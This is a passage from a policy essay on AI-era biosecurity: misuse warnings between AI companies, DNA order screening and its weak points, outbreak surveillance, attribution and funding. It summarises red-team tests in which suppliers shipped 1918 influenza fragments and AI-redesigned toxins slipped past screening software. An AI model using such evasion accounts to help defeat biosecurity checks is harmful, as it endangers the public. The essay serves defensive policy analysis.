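Companies also need a regular way to warn one another. Anthropic has shared findings with competitors case by case, including in the chikungunya investigation, but a standing arrangement could be quicker and cover more companies. Warnings needn't include anyone's research. OpenAI's system already reduces an alert to a type of activity and a level of severity, and companies could exchange similar summaries along with the details needed to recognise the account. However, one company's mistake could shut a scientist out of every leading model. To prevent that, each company should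 make its own inquiries before acting on a warning, and warnings should expire unless someone renews them. When a company bans someone for using a model in a country where that isn't allowed, it should never report the ban to other companies as a suspicion about weapons.

Governments have to give AI companies information as well as receive it from them. A company can find only some of the evidence Koblentz asks for. It can look up publications, affiliations and some funding, but it usually can't tell whether a country has an active weapons programme. Intelligence agencies may know. A small office with both biologists and intelligence analysts could take reports from companies and tell them whether an institution is a concern. It should also tell them when an institution isn't a concern, so that they don't ban honest scientists. CAISI already works with AI companies and could host such an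 office, though it would need more staff with security clearances.

Someone outside the companies should also check their decisions. Weber and Monarez reviewed a report Anthropic had already written, which is useful but different from examining the evidence and deciding whether a ban was justified. An independent panel could read a sample of closed cases each year, including those in which the company cleared the user. The panel should include both sceptics such as Koblentz and people who have spent their careers looking for weapons programmes, because the two groups interpret the same evidence so differently. It could also have testers pose as suspicious customers to find out how many dangerous users a company misses, which would avoid reading more private conversations.

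The right of appeal proposed for trusted access should also cover ordinary accounts. OpenAI plans to let business customers challenge decisions under its new system, but an individual scientist has as much to lose. Companies could also publish the results of their monitoring without naming anyone. The most useful figures would be how many conversations their classifiers flagged, how many of those a person read, how many bans followed and how many bans the company reversed. Outsiders could then use real numbers in the false-alarm calculation instead of invented ones.

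## Checking orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory services

An AI company can monitor only the people who use its models. A supplier of synthetic DNA sees an order whichever model helped design it, so it may catch customers an AI company has banned or never knew about. A laboratory sends the supplier a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of DNA, and receives the DNA by post. Nearly all of this trade is harmless. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the worry about it to 2002, when scientists in New York made working poliovirus from synthetic material without a natural sample. In 2017, according to CSIS, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, using DNA ordered by mail.

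### Why people who disagree about AI agree on this

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Checking orders also avoids most of the questions that divide experts on AI policy. It works the same way however much or little chatbots help attackers, and it covers people who use foreign or open-weight models.

Screening therefore has some unlikely supporters. The American Enterprise Institute opposes government vetting of AI models, but its *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues for checking every DNA order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law that requires screening. The other signatories included Nobel laureates, security specialists from both parties and leaders of American DNA companies, according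 to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

Some supporters of a screening law have an interest in the outcome. The law would put the work on DNA suppliers instead of AI companies, and suppliers that already screen would like their cheaper competitors to do the same. Still, companies rarely ask for regulation of their own product, so the suppliers' support makes it harder to dismiss the measure as unworkable.

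### How a supplier handles an order

Practice varies between companies. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual workflow, and with the human review that many suppliers add, *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* and the industry's own codes suggest a process like this:

1. The customer opens an account, and the supplier verifies their identity and checks that they have a plausible reason to buy DNA.
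2. The customer submits an order. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks the delivery address and method of payment.
3. If the software finds a resemblance, a specialist examines it. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so the specialist can clear some orders at this stage.
4. If the match is a real concern, the supplier finds out who will use the DNA and what for, and whether their laboratory does that kind of work.
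5. The supplier ships the order, or refuses it and, where appropriate, reports it to the police or another government agency.

According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers are responsible for spotting suspicious orders, and governments for investigating who is behind them. A supplier therefore doesn't have to prove that a customer is a terrorist. Many customers who reach the fourth step are vaccine or diagnostics researchers, who need sequences from dangerous pathogens to do their jobs.

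Specialist review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said this would miss sequences that existing methods caught, and the companies withdrew the plan within months.

### Two tests of the system

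In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a tiny, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Many suppliers at the time didn't screen orders, or screened only some of them.

In a later, larger exercise, researchers working under supervision ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history, from 38 companies. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 of them shipped the order. US rules on dangerous agents control genetic material that can directly produce an infectious virus, so selling a fragment that can't do so isn't necessarily illegal. But people who build viruses from synthetic DNA start with fragments, so a system that ignores fragments offers little protection.

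The other test, reported in *Science* in 2025, was of the screening software. A team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences changed while their predicted function stayed the same. Screening programs, which look for resemblance to known sequences, missed some of the redesigned versions. The programs' developers then issued updates that caught most of them. The team worked entirely on computers, so the study didn't establish how many of the redesigned toxins would have been poisonous.

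Microsoft has since repeated the exercise under harder conditions. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four of the updated programs on short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which was better than the standard in US guidance at the time. The other two improved after further upgrades.

The software results are more encouraging than the 1918 result, since developers can fix a program within months of learning about a weakness. But that depends on someone reporting the weakness, and attackers will have better AI too. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark in which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included getting past screening. Horvitz therefore calls for new kinds of screening, even though the updates worked. Good screening software also doesn't help if a company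 doesn't run it or ships flagged orders anyway.

### What American rules require

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, but compliance was voluntary. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a 2024 framework that would have made screening a condition of federal research funding in two stages. From April 2025, suppliers to federally funded laboratories were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From October 2026, they were to screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more and check for short pieces that could be combined into something dangerous.

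In May 2025, President Trump's order on gain-of-function research interrupted this. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and called for a plan to cover laboratories without federal funding, which do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens.

The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the second stage of the old framework would have begun. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main duties. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

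- pass every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening service that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers and screening services by posing as an attacker. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their university.

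Specialists mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that *Science* collected. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the administration had earlier proposed cutting the agency's budget. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but criticised its vague wording and the exemption for sequences below 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

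The policy's largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. Its only provision for these orders is that agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". Some suppliers will screen all their customers because running two systems is a nuisance, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen.

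### Why 95% coverage protects less than it sounds

Suppose that 20 companies sell DNA and 19 of them voluntarily screen perfectly. Coverage is then 95%, far better than the 1918 test suggests, but a malicious customer can still succeed by trying one company after another until one accepts the order. The chance of success is 5% only if the customer picks one company at random and gives up when it refuses.

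| What the customer does | What happens after a refusal | Chance of getting the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one company at random | The customer gives up | 5% |
| Keeps trying new companies | Nothing | 100% |
| Keeps trying new companies | 10% chance that the authorities stop the customer | 44% |
| Keeps trying new companies | 50% chance that the authorities stop the customer | 10% |
| Already knows which company doesn't screen | There is no refusal | 100% |

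In the fourth row, the customer has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the lax company on the first attempt. That chance halves with each further attempt, because the authorities may have stepped in by then, so the total is about 10%. Without follow-up, raising coverage from 80% to 95% only makes a persistent customer search for longer, though some people would give up out of impatience or fear.

A coverage figure based on share of sales can also mislead. If the 19 companies handle 99% of sales, someone could describe coverage as 99%, but a malicious customer could still order from a company outside that group.

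Buyers in the real market have many more suppliers to try. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include screening by more than 80% of companies. Even if that goal is met, almost 140 of 700 suppliers could still be without screening.

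Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, and the last row of the table supports this. The new American policy makes this harder. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers. Universities need the list to know where they can buy, but it also helps attackers narrow their search. Some uncertainty would remain, because a company missing from the list may still screen orders. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict, because only companies on the list could then legally sell.

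### Extending the rules to everyone

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced such a bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the research. Auditors would send companies test orders at random intervals. Penalties for breaking the rules could reach $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual. Trusted institutions could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

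Panjabi wrote in October that the bill had not advanced since its introduction. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. NTI also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which the Senate version leaves out. The sponsors should probably also add a record-keeping requirement, because an investigator tracing an outbreak needs to know who bought what. The open letter asked for one, but the Senate text doesn't state one.

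Other governments are also moving toward screening. The UK has issued guidance on checking customers, and the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law that ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes as must-pass legislation. Zakaria and colleagues write that screening has become central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the EU, the UK and New Zealand. They don't list China, and it is unclear what the Chinese government requires when a Chinese company sells DNA to a domestic customer.

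The usual objection to a national law is that a buyer refused by American suppliers can order from a company abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reply that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. This seems likely for large exporters, but small suppliers that sell only in their own region won't have that incentive. Zakaria and colleagues find that poorer countries often don't require screening because their governments haven't taken up the subject, rather than because anyone opposes it. Free screening software and help with difficult cases might achieve more there than threats to restrict market access.

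Export controls in more than 50 countries already make screening necessary for certain shipments abroad. But the controls don't apply to sales within a country, and a government punishes a supplier only if it finds out that the supplier exported something dangerous without a licence.

### Machines in the laboratory and laboratories for hire

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA on the customer's premises, so no supplier sees each order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The November policy also requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. Checking jobs as well as buyers matters because machines change hands and several people may share one.

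Gronvall objects that laboratories already own many machines without such controls. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require them to. The machines will gradually break down or become obsolete, and manufacturers could limit their use sooner by checking who buys the special chemicals that some of them need. Governments could also ask owners to register their machines, though owners who might misuse them are the least likely to respond.

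Cloud laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet for experiments that robots or staff carry out. Contract research companies offer a similar service with more human involvement. Either could supply the hands-on skill that a novice lacks, so checking DNA orders alone isn't enough.

Existing rules treat cloud laboratories mainly as sellers of DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explained that under the 2024 framework a cloud laboratory counted as a supplier if it made and distributed synthetic DNA as a service. The Senate bill uses a similar test. Neither clearly covers a laboratory that only runs experiments with DNA it receives from elsewhere. Panjabi wants more screening at cloud laboratories, and it would make sense to base this on the whole project: who the customer is, where the material came from, and what the combined steps would produce. An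 automated laboratory needs to assign someone to this review, because it lacks the human contractor who might otherwise notice that a series of ordinary jobs adds up to something alarming.

Resellers create a similar gap, since a supplier may know only the company that placed the order, not the scientist who will use the DNA. The November policy lets suppliers and resellers divide the checks, provided that together they complete all of them. That is practical, but their contract needs to specify who checks the final user, or each company may assume the other has done it.

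### Sequences that match nothing on the list

American law regulates 63 dangerous agents and toxins, or about 150 once export controls are included. CSIS warns that these lists work only until an AI tool designs a new dangerous organism, which will be on neither. This is a fair criticism, but it overstates the immediate problem. Screening software can recognise relatives of a listed agent as well as exact copies, and today's AI-designed viruses still closely resemble natural ones. An attacker would also find it hard to trust an untested design that resembled no known threat.

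CSIS proposes using a model to predict the function of ordered DNA, so that suppliers can apply stricter checks to riskier functions. This could catch a redesigned toxin whose sequence had changed too much for an ordinary comparison to detect, and spare customers the stricter checks when they order a harmless gene from a dangerous organism. The Senate bill would have NIST build prototypes of these models to supplement the list.

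Even biologists often can't reliably predict a protein's function. A predictor tuned to catch every dangerous protein would also flag many ordinary ones. One that was good at recognising what makes a virus dangerous would be useful to an attacker, so its owner would have to control access. For the next few years, suppliers should probably use function prediction to send additional orders to a specialist, not to clear orders that the existing software has flagged.

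Another proposal is to trace designs to the AI tool that produced them. Panjabi and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, on which he serves, recommend watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems. A watermark would be a recognisable pattern that the tool puts into its designs. Alternatively, the company hosting the tool could keep a protected record of the tool's designs, and a supplier could ask whether an order matches. With either method, the supplier could learn that a sequence with no natural relative came from a known tool and account. Both methods could also help investigators find the source of an attack.

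Tracing would work best for honest users and hosted tools. If a design tool's weights can be downloaded, someone who wants to hide a design's origin can modify the tool to leave out the watermark. A missing watermark therefore can't count as evidence that a sequence is safe or natural. It might justify a closer look once most legitimate designs carry one, but that is some way off.

### Cost, false alarms and confidentiality

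Checking customers costs money, and the price of DNA keeps falling. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking legitimacy when the sequence is longer than 200 nucleotides. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of the Senate bill, puts the price of DNA at some suppliers at 7 to 9 cents a nucleotide, so a gene of 1,000 nucleotides costs $70 to $90 and the check adds less than 2%. The same check would add about a third to the price of a $4 order. Cost is therefore a weak objection to screening genes, but a much better one to screening every short piece in the same way.

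Short pieces also cause more false alarms, because a short sequence can match a dangerous organism's DNA by chance. Suppliers gave this as their reason for not screening them in 2006. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, who include staff of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, suggest in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* (2026) that short pieces be judged together instead of one at a time. A single match would then mean little, but a specialist would look at a set of pieces that seemed intended for assembly into something dangerous.

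Judging the pieces together works only if someone can see all of them, and a customer may use several suppliers. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a national clearinghouse to look for related orders at different companies. The Senate bill contains a version of this idea. Suppliers would submit information about possibly dangerous orders, in a form that protects the customer's privacy, to a shared system run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation.

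Customers have good reason to want their orders kept confidential, because a drug company's order can reveal what it is working on before it has applied for a patent. Early screening programs ran on suppliers' own computers partly so that suppliers didn't have to send customers' sequences to an outside database, and the bill would exempt customer information in the shared system from public records requests. The new policy's reporting rule is a bigger worry. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and because legitimate researchers place many of those orders, the reports could name thousands of innocent people. NIST, which has yet to write the procedures, could separate routine records of flagged orders from reports that a supplier looked into a customer and remained suspicious, and only the reports should start an investigation.

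Badly written legal definitions can cause the same trouble. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox without permission and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That arguably covered the harmless virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order could send them to prison for 25 years or more. In 2006 a government advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

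*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares an international standard, the British guidance, the industry's protocol and the 2024 American framework, and finds that they agree on the main points. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and investigate the purpose of an order only when it includes a sequence of concern. A company that sets up these checks for one market can therefore use them in the others at little extra expense.

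## Detecting outbreaks early and limiting their harm

A state can avoid DNA order screening by making its own DNA, and account closures by training its own AI models. According to the US State Department, Russia and North Korea already have biological weapons programmes. Some experts conclude that society should focus mainly on surviving an attack by detecting it early, protecting people while it spreads, and treating the sick. Most of this work would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so it would be useful even if AI adds little risk.

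Federal Times' *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI* (2024) argues that "we can't regulate away all of the risk". The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange thinks the field has concentrated on the wrong attackers and invested too little in defensive technology, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a post about his interview with 80,000 Hours. The US Army has started planning along similar lines, and Tucker's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026) describes its strategy for fighting and winning in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035.

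### What exists and what is only proposed

Most of the entries below come from the fullest plan, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center. They think that the technology for early warning is mostly available, but that the United States lacks the money and organisation to use it widely.

| Measure | In use in 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater testing | A national network covering about 42% of Americans, mainly testing for known pathogens | Sequencing for unknown agents at every site within five years |
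| Sequencing patients' samples | Mostly at universities and large public health laboratories | Next-day results for priority samples at sites covering 80% of Americans |
| Air sampling | About 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, testing for known agents | Combining air samples with sewage and hospital data |
| Tracing an agent to its source | Research tools, but no working national system | A permanent service with a library of laboratories' engineering habits |
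| Vaccines and drugs | Platforms such as mRNA that developers can adapt to a new virus | Prototypes for the most worrying virus families, and hospitals always ready to run trials |
| Masks and indoor air | Existing masks, filters and ventilation | Cheaper and more comfortable masks, stockpiles for essential workers, and cleaner air in buildings |

Health agencies now learn about many outbreaks from hospitals. Software counts emergency department visits and flags unusual rises, but it can detect an outbreak only after many people have fallen ill. It can also miss a new disease that resembles a common one. COVID-19 reached the United States during flu season, and the first patients had flu-like symptoms.

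Sewage can give an earlier warning because infected people shed traces of a virus whether or not they see a doctor, and one sample from a treatment plant covers a whole community. Studies of COVID-19 found the virus in wastewater four to seven days before cases surged. But the standard test detects only a sequence chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, including material from organisms nobody has seen before. Software then compares the results with earlier samples from the same place and flags anything that is unusual, persists, or also appears nearby. Metagenomic sequencing costs much more than the standard test. It also requires a long run of samples from each site, because ordinary sewage is full of harmless microbes that could set off false alarms.

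Sewage contains human DNA as well. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would make laboratories remove it, and would bar police, immigration officials, employers and insurers from using the data unless a law expressly allowed it. They want stricter rules for sampling a single prison or campus, where results are easier to link to particular people. These protections could also help keep towns participating, since a town can refuse to take part if it thinks the government is using sewage to spy on its residents.

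The main American air-sampling programme, BioWatch, dates from 2003. Its laboratories take 12 to 36 hours to establish whether a sample shows a threat, and they test only for known agents. It played no role in detecting COVID-19, which spread from person to person in places BioWatch didn't monitor. Air sampling makes more sense for an agent like anthrax, which doesn't spread between people in that way, because the aim is to treat everyone who breathed it in before they become ill.

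### What twenty days are worth

Suppose infections double every five days and a health agency would normally begin its response when 16,000 people have been infected. If the agency began 20 days earlier, which is four doublings, only 1,000 people would have been infected (16,000 ÷ 2⁴).

However, an unusual genetic sequence in sewage is much less convincing evidence of an outbreak than a full hospital. Officials will want a second sample and confirmation from another laboratory, and they may then argue about whether to act. The table shows what happens if confirming the signal and deciding to act takes longer than it would have with a late but obvious signal.

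| Extra days to confirm and decide | Days of warning left | Infections when the response begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 15 | 5 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 16,000 |

Twenty days is also a longer lead than the four to seven days that wastewater monitoring gave for COVID-19. At the same rate of growth, a lead of four to seven days means about 40% to 60% fewer infections, and an extra week of checking would use up all of that lead. The lead could be longer for an unfamiliar virus, because doctors would take longer to recognise it.

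The United States and South Korea both found their first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020, but the United States then lost about five weeks. Its only authorised test was faulty, and federal rules kept universities and private laboratories from using their own tests on patients until late February, although they had the necessary science. In the example, five weeks is seven doublings, enough for a 128-fold increase. South Korea had emergency rules ready, approved private laboratories' tests quickly, and contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. It also traced contacts well, so testing doesn't explain the whole difference.

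Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, blames the weakness of outbreak surveillance on "a failure of system design" more than on science. One remedy is to agree in advance what each signal should trigger. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want wastewater results to trigger specific steps, such as more testing for a particular disease, and want emergency money to be released automatically once an outbreak crosses a set threshold. Officials can order extra tests on weak evidence because little is lost if they are wrong, but they should need much stronger evidence to close schools.

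A foreign government can delay a warning longer than any American agency can. Countries must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, but nobody can force them to, and reporting an outbreak can hurt trade and tourism. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose funding monitoring in high-risk regions, so that warnings depend less on what governments choose to disclose.

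### Holding out until a vaccine arrives

Chinese scientists shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers started work from it. They produced the fastest new vaccines in history, but regulators in the United States and Europe didn't authorise any until December. Having a vaccine ready in 100 days would be a great improvement, but if infections doubled every five days, they would still double 20 times in that period, turning one infection into about a million.

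Other measures have to slow the outbreak in the meantime. If testing, isolation, masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, one infection would grow to about a thousand over the same 100 days. Good masks and air filters also work before anyone has identified the virus, whether or not an AI system designed it. *Biosecurity and AI Risks and Opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes better protective equipment for airborne viruses, stockpiles for essential workers, and the capacity to make test kits very quickly. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough. But masks protect people only if they wear them, and improving the air in millions of buildings would take years, so governments have to start that work before an outbreak begins.

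To make vaccines available sooner, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want prototype vaccines for virus families that could cause a serious epidemic. They also propose paying major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams on standby and signing up private companies for a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories. They model the reserve on an arrangement in which US airlines lend aircraft to the military in an emergency.

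### Known viruses or unknown ones

Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University, would start with prototype vaccines for familiar viruses. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in harmful ways, but can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one. Kaelber rejects the idea that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation, but also thinks that biologists who dismiss the danger are encouraging complacency.

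Kaelber worries about how little work a design now takes. In 2022, about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked. By 2025, about half did. To get ten that work, a laboratory once had to test about 10,000 designs but now has to test only about 20, which a small team can manage. Because these designs still start from existing viruses, Kaelber concludes that the "cornerstone" of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

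Kaelber expects much less from slowing down the leading AI models or strengthening their safeguards, because biologists do the important design work with specialised tools. In the podcast *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), he added that much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets. This is a good argument against relying on chatbot safeguards alone, but it goes too far, because safeguards on general-purpose models can still deny help with the specialised tools and laboratory work to people who need it.

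Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put more weight on unknown agents, and want surveillance that can detect one that no existing test would recognise. The two positions can be combined because sequencing, unlike a vaccine, doesn't need a known target. A government short of money could prepare vaccines for familiar virus families and use sequencing to look for everything else, including altered versions of familiar viruses that existing tests might miss.

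Nabi (2026) objects in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the US government confuses pandemics with bioweapons. Masks work equally well against both, but an attacker may strike again, and finding that person isn't a doctor's job. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues acknowledge that public health staff train to detect disease, not to judge intent. They propose giving the health department a team with security clearances to compare unusual outbreaks with intelligence reports.

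### Using AI for defence

Edward You, who went to FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, would start before anyone is infected, whereas Kaelber would improve the response to a virus that is already spreading. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), You argues that people should discuss how AI can expand the solutions at least as much as how it adds to the threat. He helped develop the original 2010 guidance on DNA orders, and now thinks its designers did well at asking what customers were ordering but did much less to understand why. He wants to know more about the person placing the order, and with hindsight would have invited people who understand logistics and relationships between customers and vendors.

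According to the National Academies, AI already helps track and forecast epidemics, spot local clusters and decide where to send resources. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in AI for surveillance, diagnosis, treatments and tracing. The commission says biological models can sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. Google is giving governments and researchers wider access to some of its AI tools, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* (2026).

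AI will probably help with some parts of outbreak response more than others. It can pick a strange sequence out of millions or propose a hundred candidate drugs in an afternoon, but someone still has to test a drug in patients, manufacture it and get it to a rural clinic. Respondents to a survey by the think tank IST most often chose early warning as the most useful defensive application. That choice is sensible because the bottleneck in early warning is the amount of data to sift through.

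### Finding out who did it

Tracing an agent to its source, which specialists call attribution, has been slow. A Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax in 1979, and outside scientists couldn't confirm the cause until the 1990s. The FBI took seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks.

Investigators need early samples, a record of how the agent spread, and something to compare the agent with. AI could help with the comparison, because laboratories have their own habits when they put DNA together and software can learn to recognise them. In a 2020 competition, one system matched engineered plasmids, small loops of DNA used in laboratories, to the right laboratory 81.9% of the time. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, developed similar methods through its FELIX programme. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn FELIX into a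 permanent service.

That accuracy is impressive for narrowing a search but much too low for accusing a government, since nearly one answer in five was wrong. Software can't match an agent to a secret laboratory if it has no data on that laboratory's work. An attacker might plant false clues, and AI may eventually help people hide the real ones. For some time, then, genetic evidence will mainly help investigators decide where to look, and they will still need witnesses, purchase records and intelligence.

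### Whether resilience deters attackers

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also think these defences would deter some attacks, because attackers have less to gain if a country contains outbreaks quickly, even if they expect never to be caught. They consider it unrealistic to rely on keeping dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands, and threats of retaliation work poorly when nobody can tell who attacked. Better attribution would also make attackers fear being identified.

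This reasoning applies best to states that want a military advantage. A well-prepared enemy would add to the doubts such states already have about unpredictable weapons. But a state may worry less if it can protect its own side. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, note that the Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own people while making weapons. An attacker could also choose a less prepared country.

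Resilience is much less likely to discourage a group like Aum Shinrikyo, or someone who mainly wants to cause fear. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, yet the cleanup cost billions of dollars. Other specialists agree that biological attacks are unusually hard to deter. CGSR (2026), the summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that the usual means of deterrence won't be enough. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) argues that denial, or preventing an attacker from succeeding, is insufficient by itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues distinguish resilience from denial, but both work by making an attack achieve less, so the same warning probably applies to resilience.

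There may never be good evidence on whether better defences deter attacks, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. The case for them doesn't depend on deterrence, though, because they would also save lives in an outbreak.

### Money, speed and excuses

Defences are expensive, and governments tend to pay for them during a crisis and then lose interest. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the federal government spent about $500 million on the wastewater network between 2021 and 2024, all of it emergency money. They contrast this with highways and airports, which have their own trust funds, and propose a similar fund for early warning, with contracts lasting five to ten years.

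These sums are small compared with the damage a pandemic can do. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A $500 million network would pay for itself if it reduced a loss of that size by about 0.004%. The existing network might not achieve even that against a new virus, because it mostly tests for known ones, but a much more expensive version would still need to prevent only a small fraction of the loss to pay for itself.

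Recent budget proposals have gone the other way. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists cuts that the Trump administration proposed:

- $361 million, or about 36%, from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs
- $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products
- about $5.4 billion, or half the budget, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

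These are the administration's priorities, but Congress decides what agencies can spend. International work gets far less money. Scharfman and Strahle report that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year.

Detection comes too late for the first victims, which is another objection to it. They may be most of the victims if the agent doesn't spread between people. But nearly all the harm from a contagious agent comes later, and early detection can still prevent much of it.

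Attackers may also improve faster than defenders. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI models can improve very quickly, while factories, clinics and ventilation systems can't. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, but a defender needs a treatment that works and a way to deliver it to everyone. One counterargument is that attackers have to do slow physical work too, and that masks and clean air don't need a new version for each new virus. The difference in speed is a good reason for governments to buy the defenses that take longest to build first, since they can update software during an outbreak but can't build a mask factory in a week.

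Finally, talk of resilience can become an excuse for weak prevention. An AI company would presumably rather have taxpayers buy more masks than have a regulator delay its next model. It could cite Kaelber's doubts about model safeguards to support that preference, although Kaelber also wants some prevention specific to AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are harder to cite for this purpose because they also call for mandatory testing of AI models and screening of DNA orders. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, similarly wants a layered system in place before AI-enabled weapons become a proven threat. An official who cites resilience as a reason to drop a safeguard should have to show that money for resilience is already budgeted.

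## Choosing a combination of measures

A government with limited money has to decide which of these measures to start with and estimate how much protection they give together. Individual experts disagree about both, so studies in which many people answer the same questions are a better starting point.

### What a panel of experts predicted

The most relevant study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change if AI gained certain abilities, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

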